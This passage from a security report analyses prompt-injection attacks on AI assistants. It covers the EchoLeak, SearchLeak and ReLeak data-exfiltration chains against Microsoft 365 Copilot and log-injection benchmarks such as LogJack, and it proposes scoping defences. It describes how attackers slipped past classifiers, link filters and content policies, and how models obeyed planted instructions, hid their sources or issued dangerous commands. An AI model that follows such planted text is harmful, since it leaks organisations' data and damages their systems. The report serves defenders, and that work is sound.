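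In a 2026 laboratory test, Gibney gave a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, an email containing hidden instructions to summarise false information and not mention the real text. All ten summaries gave a false date and an invoice amount more than five times the real one, and none mentioned the hidden instructions. Gibney deliberately used no defences, so the result doesn't contradict the low success rates in LLMail-Inject. All ten runs used the same email with the model's randomness set to zero, so they are closer to one result than ten.

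Gibney recommends giving the model only the text that the recipient can see. That would have stopped this attack, and it suits a tool that summarises everyday email. A phishing-detection tool would lose evidence if it discarded the hidden text, but ordinary software could measure that text and give the model its length instead of its words.

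## EchoLeak: one email and the data its reader could reach

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers questions about a user's mail, files and chats. Although it did not affect a security assistant, it is relevant here because researchers combined an outside email, an assistant with broad read access and an outbound channel in a working attack on a real product. Tenable only proposed a similar data theft for Gemini Cloud Assist. Unlike Permiso's later attack on Copilot, EchoLeak did not require the user to click a link.

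Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025. Ravia (2025) gives the team's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. *EchoLeak*, a separate analysis by Reddy and Gujral (2025), relies on public information and includes no experiments.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The attacker sends an employee an email. Any outsider can do this, and the employee doesn't have to open it. Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier should have kept the email away from the model, but Aim Labs got past it by writing the instructions as though they were for the employee and never mentioning AI. Ordinary business email is full of requests to the reader, so a classifier can't treat every request as an attack.

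The email then sits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it to answer a question. Copilot looks for material relevant to the question, so it would rarely retrieve an email on a single subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote one long email with sections on several common topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. Copilot had no safeguard at this step to keep an outsider's email out of a prompt that also contained the company's confidential records.

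The planted text instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its prompt. That could include the earlier conversation, the emails and files Copilot had retrieved for the question, and details such as the user's name. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to use data that the text's author isn't allowed to see. Copilot's permission checks didn't prevent this because the employee was allowed to read the data.

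Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files. Ravia describes a narrower risk, in which the attack chain could leak whatever was already in the model's prompt. That depended largely on what the employee had asked. A question about leave might expose very little, while one about a planned takeover could bring the takeover documents into the same prompt as the attacker's instructions.

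To get the data out, the model wrote a link to the attacker's server and added the data to the address. Copilot's link filter removed external links from answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot used. Markdown also lets a writer put a link's label in one place and its address in another, and the filter missed links written that way. At this stage, the employee would still have had to click the link to send the data.

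An image removed the need for a click, since a browser loads images as soon as an answer appears. The filter missed images for the same reason it missed links. The next safeguard was the page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft services were. One of them, part of Teams, would fetch content from any address it received. Aim Labs pointed the image at this service and put the attacker's address inside the request. The policy allowed the browser to contact Teams, and Teams then sent the data to the attacker's server.

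Aim Labs had already found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams route needed no action from the employee.

Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have drawn attention to the strange email. The planted text included an instruction that, for compliance reasons, the email should not be mentioned, and Copilot did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral think the employee would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

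### Severity, fix and known use

EchoLeak's public catalogue number is CVE-2025-32711. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity as 9.3 out of 10, or critical, in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5, based on a serious loss of confidentiality but no damage to data or services.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have protected customers during the four months before the full fix. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been attacked, and the details became public on 11 June.

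EchoLeak was therefore demonstrated on a real product but not seen in use as an attack. Willison, in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls it an extended version of earlier attacks on other products. Reddy and Gujral go too far when they present it as the first known case in which prompt injection led to data theft from a production AI system. EchoLeak's advance was to get past several safeguards in a major product without the employee doing anything with the email itself. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved it.

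### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, described another attack chain in the same product. It targeted Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through a company's mail, meetings and files. The attack started when an employee clicked a link. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so link-checking software was unlikely to block it.

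The address contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot carried out the attacker's request as though the employee had typed it. A model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from the text it retrieves would have resisted EchoLeak but not SearchLeak, because in SearchLeak Copilot received the attacker's words as the user's instructions.

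SearchLeak also gave the attacker more control over what to steal. With EchoLeak, the records in the prompt depended largely on the employee's own question. SearchLeak let the attacker specify the search in their instructions, and it could cover anything the employee had access to in the mailbox, calendar, SharePoint or OneDrive. Varonis demonstrated this by taking the title of an email, which in its example contained a two-factor login code.

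The attack sent the data out in the address of an image, as EchoLeak had. A Microsoft safeguard made the browser show the model's output as plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. While the answer was still appearing, the browser tried to load the image. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search then fetched a picture from an attacker's address that contained the stolen title.

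Varonis identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft's entry for that number doesn't use the name SearchLeak, but it describes a matching information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that requires some user action. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives the same number, so we can be fairly confident it is correct.

Microsoft published the entry on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Varonis released the details. It rated the flaw critical, recorded no exploitation, and said it had already fixed the problem with no action needed from customers. Neither company explained what Microsoft had changed.

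Microsoft gave SearchLeak a numerical score of only 6.5, although The Hacker News reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score uses the same ratings as Intruder's 7.5 for EchoLeak, except that SearchLeak requires the user to click a link, which accounts for the whole difference. That requirement seems to offer little protection, because the link goes to a real Microsoft page.

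### Three more ways out

In December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026) calls them *ReLeak*. Each began with an email that Copilot later processed as part of a normal request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection stopped none of them.

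Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. This fits the laboratory results on log summaries, in which believable claims worked better than orders. The three chains differed in how the data left:

- **Images:** Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Bing fetched it.
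- **Generated files:** Copilot created a file with a link that contained the data, and Microsoft's background software opened the link. The researchers did this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that it could happen after the conversation had ended.
- **Code:** Copilot ran a Python program that sent the data straight to the attacker's server. Microsoft's documentation had said that the environment for running such programs blocked outgoing traffic.

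The table compares these chains with the two earlier ones.

| Chain | CVE number | What started it | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | An email, then a question that retrieved it | A Teams service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | A click on a Microsoft link | Bing image search | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | CVE-2026-124115 | An email, then a request that made Copilot process it | Bing | 15 November 2026 |
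| ReLeak, generated files | CVE-2026-124132 | The same | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | CVE-2026-78501 | The same | A program that Copilot ran | 17 September 2026 |

Cato knew of no customers harmed through ReLeak. It reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took between four weeks and three and a half months to fix each one.

Researchers found other serious flaws in Microsoft's assistants in 2026. Rubrik Zero Labs used a malicious document to make Copilot run code, escape its isolated environment and take further instructions from the attacker, and Varonis found a one-click attack chain against the consumer version of Copilot, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports.

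### Why fixing one link at a time isn't enough

Each fix blocked a particular route but left the model without a firm boundary between instructions and data. A SoylentNews article about SearchLeak calls such safeguards "ad hoc", and Microsoft 365 Copilot's record supports that description. Microsoft improved its defences after EchoLeak, but the same team still found three new chains.

The content security policy controls which sites the browser may contact, but not what those sites do next. In four of the five chains, a Microsoft service sent the data to the attacker's server. The policy can't stop this kind of theft if any site it trusts will fetch an address that a stranger supplies. Varonis advises organisations to check their own lists of trusted sites for such services. Bing appears in both SearchLeak and ReLeak, but Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say whether the researchers used the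 same Bing feature.

These routes also make theft harder to notice. A company that monitors its own network would see an employee's browser connect to Teams or Bing, which happens all day. In the generated-file chain, the final request comes from Microsoft's systems and doesn't pass through the employee's computer.

Reddy and Gujral conclude that only several layers of defence can contain such attacks. Layers do help, but multiplying their success rates gives too much confidence. Suppose that four safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently. An attack would get past all four with a probability of

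0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

That figure might apply to an attacker who sends random emails, but Aim Labs worked on one safeguard at a time until it found a way past each. The link filter missed one form of Markdown every time, so once the team knew this, the chance that the whole chain worked depended mainly on the less predictable steps: getting past the classifier, getting Copilot to retrieve the email and getting the model to obey it.

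Microsoft's repairs stopped the reported attack chains, apparently before any criminal used them, so an attacker who wants to steal data this way has to find a new route each time. Cato concluded that Microsoft has made "too little progress", but it sells AI security products and so has a reason to stress that conclusion. Still, AI agents are making new routes easier to find, and Cato used them to write and test its malicious prompts. Copilot also keeps gaining features that can contact other systems, and each new feature needs its own check.

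A more lasting fix would remove something every version of the attack needs. Reddy and Gujral point out that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in a theoretical table of defences, they predict that using only internal sources by default would not stop the theft. Their text is more convincing here, because the model can't follow instructions in an email that never enters its prompt. However, this restriction would not have stopped SearchLeak, and it would make a phishing-triage assistant useless.

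### What carries over to a security assistant

A security assistant that handles reported phishing is exposed to hostile email, as the assistant in EchoLeak was, but an attacker can get it to read an email more easily. Aim Labs had to guess what an employee might ask and write an email that matched many questions, whereas a triage agent reads every reported email, whatever its subject. However, the agent might treat a request to collect sensitive information as a sign of phishing.

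Many security assistants also have wide reach. Security Copilot, for example, can normally read whatever the analyst using it can. An assistant may also reach more than official permissions suggest. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* notes that outdated sharing settings and overly broad groups often give employees access to more than the company intended, and an assistant finds such material much faster than a person. Microsoft also had to fix a fault that let its office Copilot summarise emails marked confidential despite data protection policies, with no attacker involved.

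EchoLeak could take only what was in the prompt, so how much data an assistant retrieves for one alert matters, as well as how much it can access in total. If the model can also write its own database queries, planted text might direct it to retrieve more, as SearchLeak's instructions did.

We can't assume that a security assistant has an outbound channel just because Microsoft 365 Copilot had several. An organisation has to check each product for the following:

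- **Images:** Does the screen load an image from an address that the model wrote, either while the answer is appearing or afterwards? The same question applies to tickets and chat messages that contain a copy of the answer.
- **Links:** Can the analyst click on a link in the answer, and does any program fetch the linked page to show a preview? A preview can send the data without a click.
- **Web access:** Can the model open a web address or look one up in an outside service? Phishing tools often open the links in a suspicious email to see where they lead. This alone reveals no internal data, because the attacker wrote those addresses. It becomes dangerous if the model can add data to an address before the tool opens it.
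- **Messages and files:** Can the assistant send email, post in a channel that outsiders can read, or create files that other software will process?
- **Code:** Can the assistant run programs, and has anyone tested whether those programs can reach the internet?

A security team can test for these channels without writing a successful prompt injection. A tester signs in as an analyst and asks the assistant to include an image whose address points to a server the team controls and contains an invented word. If the word appears in the server's log, the channel is open. This is a better test than sending the assistant a hostile email, because a model that ignores the instructions in one email may follow them in another with different wording.

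The tester should count a request from any source as a positive result, since it may come from the vendor's computers. The team should keep watching the log after the conversation ends, because in ReLeak's generated-file chain the data could leave later. The team also needs to repeat the test whenever the vendor adds a feature that can load, send or create anything.

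## LogJack: what happens when the log reader can run commands

An assistant that can run commands can do damage even if it cannot send data out. Planted text might get it to delete files, open a firewall or install the attacker's software. In April 2026 Harsh Shah published LogJack, a laboratory benchmark of how often models issue commands planted in logs. The models played the role of debugging agents, which read a cloud system's logs to diagnose failures and then run commands to fix them. Such agents mostly serve engineers, but a security assistant that can respond to attacks works similarly and reads many of the same logs.

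### How often the models issued planted commands

LogJack contains 42 entries in the formats of real cloud logs, of which 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless controls. Shah gave each entry to eight models five times under each of three versions of the standing instructions, which differed in whether the model could apply fixes. Each model therefore had 160 attack trials under each version. The test software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

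The main measure is how often a model issued the planted command word for word. When the instructions allowed fixes, the rate ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024. Six of the eight models issued a command that downloads a program from the internet and runs it immediately. If such a command ran, the attacker could run a program of their choice without having to influence the model any further.

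When the instructions told the models only to investigate, Llama still issued planted commands in 48 of 160 trials (30.0%). Every other model did so in under 2% of trials, or three at most.

Sonnet could still have a low failure rate despite scoring 0%. If a model had a 1.9% chance of issuing the planted command in each trial, and the trials were independent, it would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 160 trials. However, five attempts at the same entry aren't really independent. If we count only the 32 different entries, a model with a failure rate of about 9% would have the same 5% chance of showing no failures.

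### Dangerous commands that the attacker didn't write

Sonnet copied a planted command in 0% of trials, but it issued a dangerous command of its own in 19.4%. The scoring for the first figure looked for the attacker's exact command, while the scoring for the second looked for patterns typical of dangerous commands, whatever their source.

Suppose a log entry falsely reports that a disk is full and supplies a command to delete a folder. A model could reject that command but still believe the report and write its own command to delete something else, so the company would lose files even though the attacker's command never ran.

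The 19.4% isn't a count of successful attacks, because deleting temporary files is sometimes the right repair and pattern matching can't show whether the planted text led the model to do it. Pattern matching can also miss a harmful command written in an unusual way.

Shah also found cases where the model removed an obviously malicious part of the planted command and issued the rest, and calls this behaviour "sanitize and execute". An attacker could exploit it by including something blatant for the model to remove alongside the change they really want. A test that counts only exact copies of the planted command might record the edited version as a success for the model.

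The harmless controls help explain high scores. A model that acts on harmless entries as readily as on attacks will follow almost any log, so an attacker doesn't need clever wording to control it. Training such a model to recognise malicious commands would only partly help, because a command that is safe on one server can cause an outage on another. Ignoring every suggestion in a log would discard legitimate advice, since some genuine error messages recommend a command. A safer agent would treat each suggestion as a possible explanation to check against other evidence.

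Shah, LogJack's only author, made the attack entries by hand, so they reflect one person's ideas about what an attacker would write. The gap between 0% and 86.2% is far too large to be due to chance on this set of entries, but the figures can't predict how often a real attacker would succeed against either model.

### Why commercial filters missed the attacks

Shah also ran the 32 attack entries through several cloud companies' prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged only the most obvious one, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's filter missed most of them. But Prompt Shield and Model Armor both caught the same text when Shah submitted it outside a log.

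Shah attributes the difference to the log formatting. In a log entry, the planted instruction sits among timestamps, service names and error codes, so the whole entry looks like ordinary machine output. The filters seem to detect an instruction on its own but miss it in a log entry.

A SIEM already splits log lines into named fields, so the software could easily send the filter only the contents of each attacker-controlled field. LogJack's results suggest that the filter would then catch more of the paper's attacks, but each user would also have to check how many harmless fields it flagged.

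An attacker can get past a filter that checks fields individually by splitting an instruction across several log entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this "context stitching" in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Each entry looks harmless on its own, but the model reads them together and can combine the pieces. The technique succeeded in 76.4% of their laboratory tests.

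Formatting may not be the only reason filters fail. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a peer-reviewed paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that could read logs and run commands on three simulated online services. The attacker had no special access, but used a program to send requests that caused errors, which the service logged together with the attacker's text. The large number of errors also set off the alert that started the agent.

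The planted text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a fix that would weaken the system, such as installing an old version of a program with a known flaw. Over 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents chose the attacker's fix about 90% of the time. The lowest rate for any combination of agent and model was 82.2%.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten stock phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, on the combination that had been easiest to mislead. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs.

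The filters also missed most of the false diagnoses. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15%. Pasquini and colleagues think this is because the text offers the agent a way to complete its task rather than telling it to abandon the task, so it looks much more like technical advice than an attack.

Both explanations could be right. Shah's comparison is good evidence that formatting hides some attacks, because the same words triggered the filters when checked on their own. In the other experiment the detectors checked whole lines of output, so formatting may have contributed there too. Running the false diagnoses through the filters without the surrounding log text would show how much. If the filters still missed them, sending fields separately would do little against a careful attacker, and an organisation would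 need designs that don't depend on detection.

### Telling a model not to act, and removing its tools

In LogJack's investigate-only trials, the models could still issue commands, so the restriction depended on each model following its instructions. Llama often didn't.

Without the command tool, the model can still write a command in its answer, but the assistant's software has no function to run it. An organisation can check this by inspecting the software, without testing thousands of attacks. It also doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment when the vendor changes the model, provided the new version doesn't bring back the tool.

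Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly recommends giving any agent that reads untrusted content read-only access with the fewest possible permissions, and having a separate agent carry out trusted actions. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also want companies to enforce limits outside the prompt, since someone can get a model to ignore the prompt.

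AWS's DevOps Agent, a commercial product of the kind LogJack imitates, investigates faults in cloud systems. For customers who write their own permissions, AWS recommends read-only access, restricted to particular resources where possible. Customers can also let the agent make changes. According to Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a developer's account of using the feature, a person has to approve each change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. If the person approves a change to one firewall rule, an agent misled by planted text can't use those credentials to delete a database, even if its role would normally permit it.

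Read-only permissions don't always make a command tool safe, because they may stop the agent from changing anything in the cloud account but still let it run programs on its own computer. If that computer can reach the internet, a planted command could download the attacker's program or send out records the agent has read. A tool that only runs database queries is much easier to restrict than one that accepts any command.

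| Restriction | What enforces it | What planted text could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to make changes | The model | Any change that its tools and permissions allow |
| Approval of each change | A person | A harmful change that the person mistakes for a good repair |
| Read-only permissions | The system that holds the data | Reading anything the account can read, and perhaps sending it out |
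| No tool for running commands | The assistant's software | A false answer, or misuse of any other tools |

Whether a person approves a repair depends on what they see. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' tests, the agent adopted the attacker's false diagnosis and added the exact version of the web server, which the planted text hadn't mentioned. This detail came from the system itself and made the harmful repair look better researched. Because it was correct, an engineer who checked it might trust the rest.

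AWS keeps a journal of DevOps Agent's activity that the agent can't alter, so planted text can't get the agent to delete the record of what it did. The journal helps only once someone reads it, and by then a bad change may already have done damage.

### What a read-only assistant can still get wrong

LogJack measures only the commands a model runs, so a model can score 0% and still give a false account of the log. Pandey and Bhujang got false labels and summaries from a model with no tools. A company choosing a model by its LogJack score would learn very little about whether to trust the model's summaries.

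A false answer can also lead to the change that withholding the tool was meant to prevent. If a read-only assistant recommends the attacker's repair and an engineer copies it into a terminal, it runs with the engineer's permissions, which may be much broader than the assistant's. Pasquini and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful when the agent recommended the harmful repair, whether or not it ran the commands. Their success rate isn't directly comparable with LogJack's, which covers only commands that a model issued.

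Another risk that LogJack doesn't measure is that the assistant reads too much. To investigate an alert, an assistant has to request more records, and planted text can influence which ones. At the expenses portal, for example, the attacker's text might claim that a fault in the payroll system caused the failed logins and suggest checking its administrators' accounts. An assistant that followed this advice would only read data, but its answer could then include the administrators' names. Whether the attacker sees them depends on the outbound channels.

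Karanjai and colleagues come closer to measuring these risks with LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are malicious. The attacks on three commercially available models aimed to hide the attacker's activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 88.2%. These rates cover several goals, so they don't measure how often extracting information in particular would work.

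False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get. An attacker who can make harmless events look malicious could fill the analysts' queue with them, and an organisation that checks only for attacks labelled benign wouldn't notice.

Karanjai and colleagues then combined log filtering, stronger model instructions and checks on the model's answers. This reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked. At that rate, an attacker who planted text in 50 alerts would mislead the assistant about four times on average. If the assistant only writes summaries, analysts might catch those errors by checking the original records, but an agent that can run commands may have acted on the planted text before anyone looks.

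## Limiting what the assistant can read for each alert

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has no command tool, as long as it can read records and has an outbound channel. An organisation can set the read scope once, by giving the assistant a role at installation, so that the assistant can read the same records for every alert, or it can set a new scope for each alert. Five controls help set the scope for each alert. They determine whose rights a search uses, how long those rights last, which rows the search can return, which fields the model receives, and what happens when the assistant needs to read more.

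### How much one alert can expose

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and keeps 90 days of records about each of them. If a user-day is one employee's records for one day, the company holds

10,000 × 90 = 900,000 user-days.

An assistant that can read everything has all 900,000 within reach on every alert. Now suppose an alert concerns a phishing email that three employees received, and a week of their records is enough to find out what happened. The assistant then needs

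3 × 7 = 21 user-days,

or about one part in 43,000 of the total. If planted text takes over the model completely, it can collect those 21 user-days and no more. Better wording won't get the attacker any further, because ordinary software enforces the limit when it returns the records.

The count gives every user-day equal weight, but one day of an administrator's records may be more useful to an intruder than a month of a temporary worker's. Detection rules and lists of unpatched machines don't belong to any user, so they need separate restrictions.

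### Whose rights the search uses

Delegated access, which Security Copilot normally uses, limits each search to what the analyst may read. This helps less when the analyst has broad access. The assistant can read 180,000 user-days when it works for an analyst who covers an office of 2,000 people, and all 900,000 when it works for a senior analyst who can read everything.

In a scenario that Microsoft published in June 2026, a finance analyst asks an agent a routine question about a supplier. Someone has tampered with the description of one of the agent's tools, so the agent also collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends them out. The agent searched for the invoices with the analyst's permissions, so no access check failed. Delegated access limits an agent to what its user can access, and other controls have to restrict it further.

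A narrow agent identity is still the better choice for triage that starts without an analyst, and official guidance also favours separate identities. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, tells developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. Microsoft (2026) recommends the same and says each agent should have a named owner. It also warns teams to decide in advance whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or a mix, because otherwise investigators may not be able to tell who authorised an action.

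### A credential for one case

A credential, such as a digital token, proves that an account may read something. For this control, a trusted service issues a new credential when an alert opens. The credential specifies the case, the records it covers and an expiry time, and the database checks the credential on every search. The credential stops working when the case closes.

Giving the assistant a short-lived credential that covers only one alert's records keeps cases apart, so text planted in a phishing report can't make it read the records for an unrelated stolen laptop. Someone who steals the credential also has little time to use it. Expiry alone does little against planted text, because the model follows the text while the credential is still valid, so most of the protection comes from how few records the credential covers.

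The Australian-led guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and warns against checking permissions only once at start-up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells developers to tie permissions to the current task "rather than to a persistent agent identity". Microsoft prefers to keep the identity and make the extra permissions temporary. These approaches are compatible because an agent can have one lasting account that can read almost nothing until a case opens.

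The main drawback is extra software that can fail. An investigation that runs for three days needs its access renewed, and a failed renewal at night stops the work.

Expiry also leaves what the model has already read in its context, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out. Suppose an analyst works through five alerts in one conversation, each giving the assistant access to a different 21 user-days of data. Planted text in the fifth alert could then reach as many as 105 user-days, although four of the credentials have expired. The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for every case and carry over no stored memory.

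### Searches limited to the alert

The assistant's software can add limits on users, machines and dates to every search before it runs. Even if the model writes a query for the whole company, the database returns only the rows within those limits.

The limits have to apply to every table in the query. If a query combines sign-ins with mail records and the software filters only the sign-ins, the query may return mail from outside the case. A safer design copies the permitted rows into a temporary database and lets the model search only that. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) used a similarly small extract in a laboratory test, though not as a security measure. The extract held the logs of two machines from 25 minutes before an alert to 5 minutes after it.

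Commercial products offer coarser limits. Microsoft lets Sentinel administrators define scopes, for example by region or business unit, and tag each new row as it arrives. Users with a scope see only the rows that carry its tag. tomasbeerthuis (2026) announced the public preview on Microsoft's community site in March. An organisation can have at most 100 scopes, Sentinel can't tag records it already holds, and Defender's XDR tables don't support the feature. Scopes suit regional teams, but a separate scope for each alert would need custom software around the query.

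Palo Alto Networks also offers row-level limits on queries in its Cortex products. However, Palo Alto Networks' *Manage user scope* warns that some features don't respect scope limits, so an organisation should test the exact route its assistant uses.

Narrow scopes can hide alerts without anyone noticing. In Sentinel, if a custom detection rule omits the column that holds the scope, analysts restricted to a scope can't see the rule's alerts. Microsoft also says that its scoped identity detections leave out a type of Entra ID alert. An assistant with the same limits would miss those alerts too.

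### Fields the model never receives

Even 21 user-days of data can include a password or a confidential message. Software can remove or mask these before the data reaches the model. Microsoft's 2026 guidance recommends limits based on the label and sensitivity of data as well as its location.

Withholding secrets is the easiest restriction to justify, since a model rarely needs the value of a password to explain an alert. The software can replace each secret with a label such as "key 3" and use the same label wherever that key appears, so the model can still detect that two machines used it. Access keys often have a recognisable format, but a password typed into a command may look like any other word, so the software will miss some passwords.

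To investigate a phishing report, the assistant needs the body of the reported email but seldom the rest of the mailbox. Message bodies matter much less for a strange sign-in, where each email's sender, recipient and time are often enough. Microsoft has separate permissions for email metadata and email content, so an administrator can grant access to metadata only. Withholding message bodies the assistant doesn't need keeps any text planted in them away from the model.

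Records of other investigations could show an intruder what the security team knows. But if the assistant can't see them, it may treat two parts of one intrusion as separate problems. In Sentinel, users with limited scopes can open an incident if at least one of its alerts is in scope, but details outside their scope stay hidden. An assistant's software could similarly report only that another open case involves the same machine and send both cases to an analyst.

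### What happens when the investigation follows a lead

An investigation may not stay at 21 user-days. In the phishing example, it could grow like this:

| What the assistant finds | Employees in scope | Days | User-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three employees received the email | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| The address that signed in to one account also signed in to 40 others | 43 | 7 | 301 |
| One of those accounts had a strange sign-in three weeks earlier | 43 | 30 | 1,290 |
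| That account opened files on a server that 600 employees use, including the 43 | 600 | 30 | 18,000 |

Three reasonable steps have made the scope 857 times larger, although it still covers only 2% of the company's records. Much of the growth is unnecessary. The third finding concerns a single account, so the assistant could read 30 days for that account and 7 for the other 42:

1 × 30 + 42 × 7 = 324 user-days, instead of 1,290.

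The fifth control is to require approval, or at least a log entry, whenever the scope grows. Approval takes time. Suppose the team gets 200 alerts a day, and 30 of them need their scope widened twice. At two minutes per request, analysts spend two hours a day on approvals. If each request waits 15 minutes for an answer, each of the 30 alerts takes half an hour longer, and an alert that arrives at night may wait until morning.

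Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. Waiting half an hour would cancel much of the time an assistant saves. He would rather people set the policy and thresholds, and approve only the important decisions.

Frequent requests may also make approval a habit. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests may have been sensible. But a request caused by an attacker's planted text would arrive among ordinary ones, with a reason written by a model that had just read that text. The approver should see the names, the dates and the original record behind the lead, as well as the model's explanation.

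Logging causes no delay, but it can't recover data that has already left the organisation. Microsoft's 2026 guidance recommends recording the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource it accessed and the user it acted for. David C adds that failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. For example, a refused search for the finance director's mail during a routine alert would be worth investigating.

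A threshold can combine the two. If the software logs any growth up to 500 user-days and asks for approval above that, the first two leads in the example go through automatically, provided the second adds only one account's history. The file server needs approval, so the analyst answers one request instead of three. Access to an administrator's records could require approval regardless of size. The Australian-led guidance says designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

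The threshold has to apply to the running total, or planted text could widen the scope one employee at a time. Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate version, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily get more within limits that its owner sets. Each temporary grant uses up part of a budget, and repeated requests use up more. Their scheme can also forbid a session from combining all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, which would leave a security assistant without an outbound channel. They haven't tested the proposal and say that how well it would work is an open question.

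### When the attacker chooses the scope

These limits fail if an attacker can choose which employees are in scope. Suppose the software identifies the relevant employees by looking for names in the reported email. An attacker can write a message that mentions the finance director, two system administrators and the head of security, whose names may be on the company's website. The software then adds all four to the case, and instructions elsewhere in the email tell the model to search their records. A prompt-injection filter is unlikely to flag the names, because they require no hidden text or suspicious wording.

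The scope should therefore come from fields that the defender's own systems wrote. For an email, the mail server's delivery record shows who received it and when, whereas the sender writes the visible "To" line. For a suspicious program, endpoint software identifies the machine and the signed-in account.

The software also has to consider who chose the value in the field. At the expenses portal, the company's server records every failed login, but the attacker typed the usernames, so anyone could bring the finance director's account into scope by trying that username. A successful sign-in is better evidence, since the attacker must have had a working password or some other way in. Attackers also choose whom to email, so even an accurate delivery record gives them some influence over the scope. If a phishing email reaches 2,000 employees, the software could begin with the person who reported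 it and anyone who clicked the link.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) turns this idea into a general rule. Its system, IntentCap, assigns each part of a permission to one source. For instance, a destination can come from the user's request but not from text in a document. A model proposes the permission, and ordinary software checks where each value came from before the agent acts. In a SOC, the same check could reject a request to read an employee's records if the employee's name appeared only in an email body.

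In a laboratory evaluation, IntentCap wrongly allowed none of 3,746 security-sensitive events. When Zheng and colleagues treated all the sources as equally trustworthy, it wrongly allowed 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have blocked (94%). That is good evidence for distinguishing between sources by trustworthiness, but the researchers haven't yet tested IntentCap against attackers who adapt to it.

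*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a less strict approach, in which a classifier predicts the permissions a task needs from its description. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions if someone has poisoned the description. A SOC could cause this by accident if its ticketing system copied an email's subject line into the task description.

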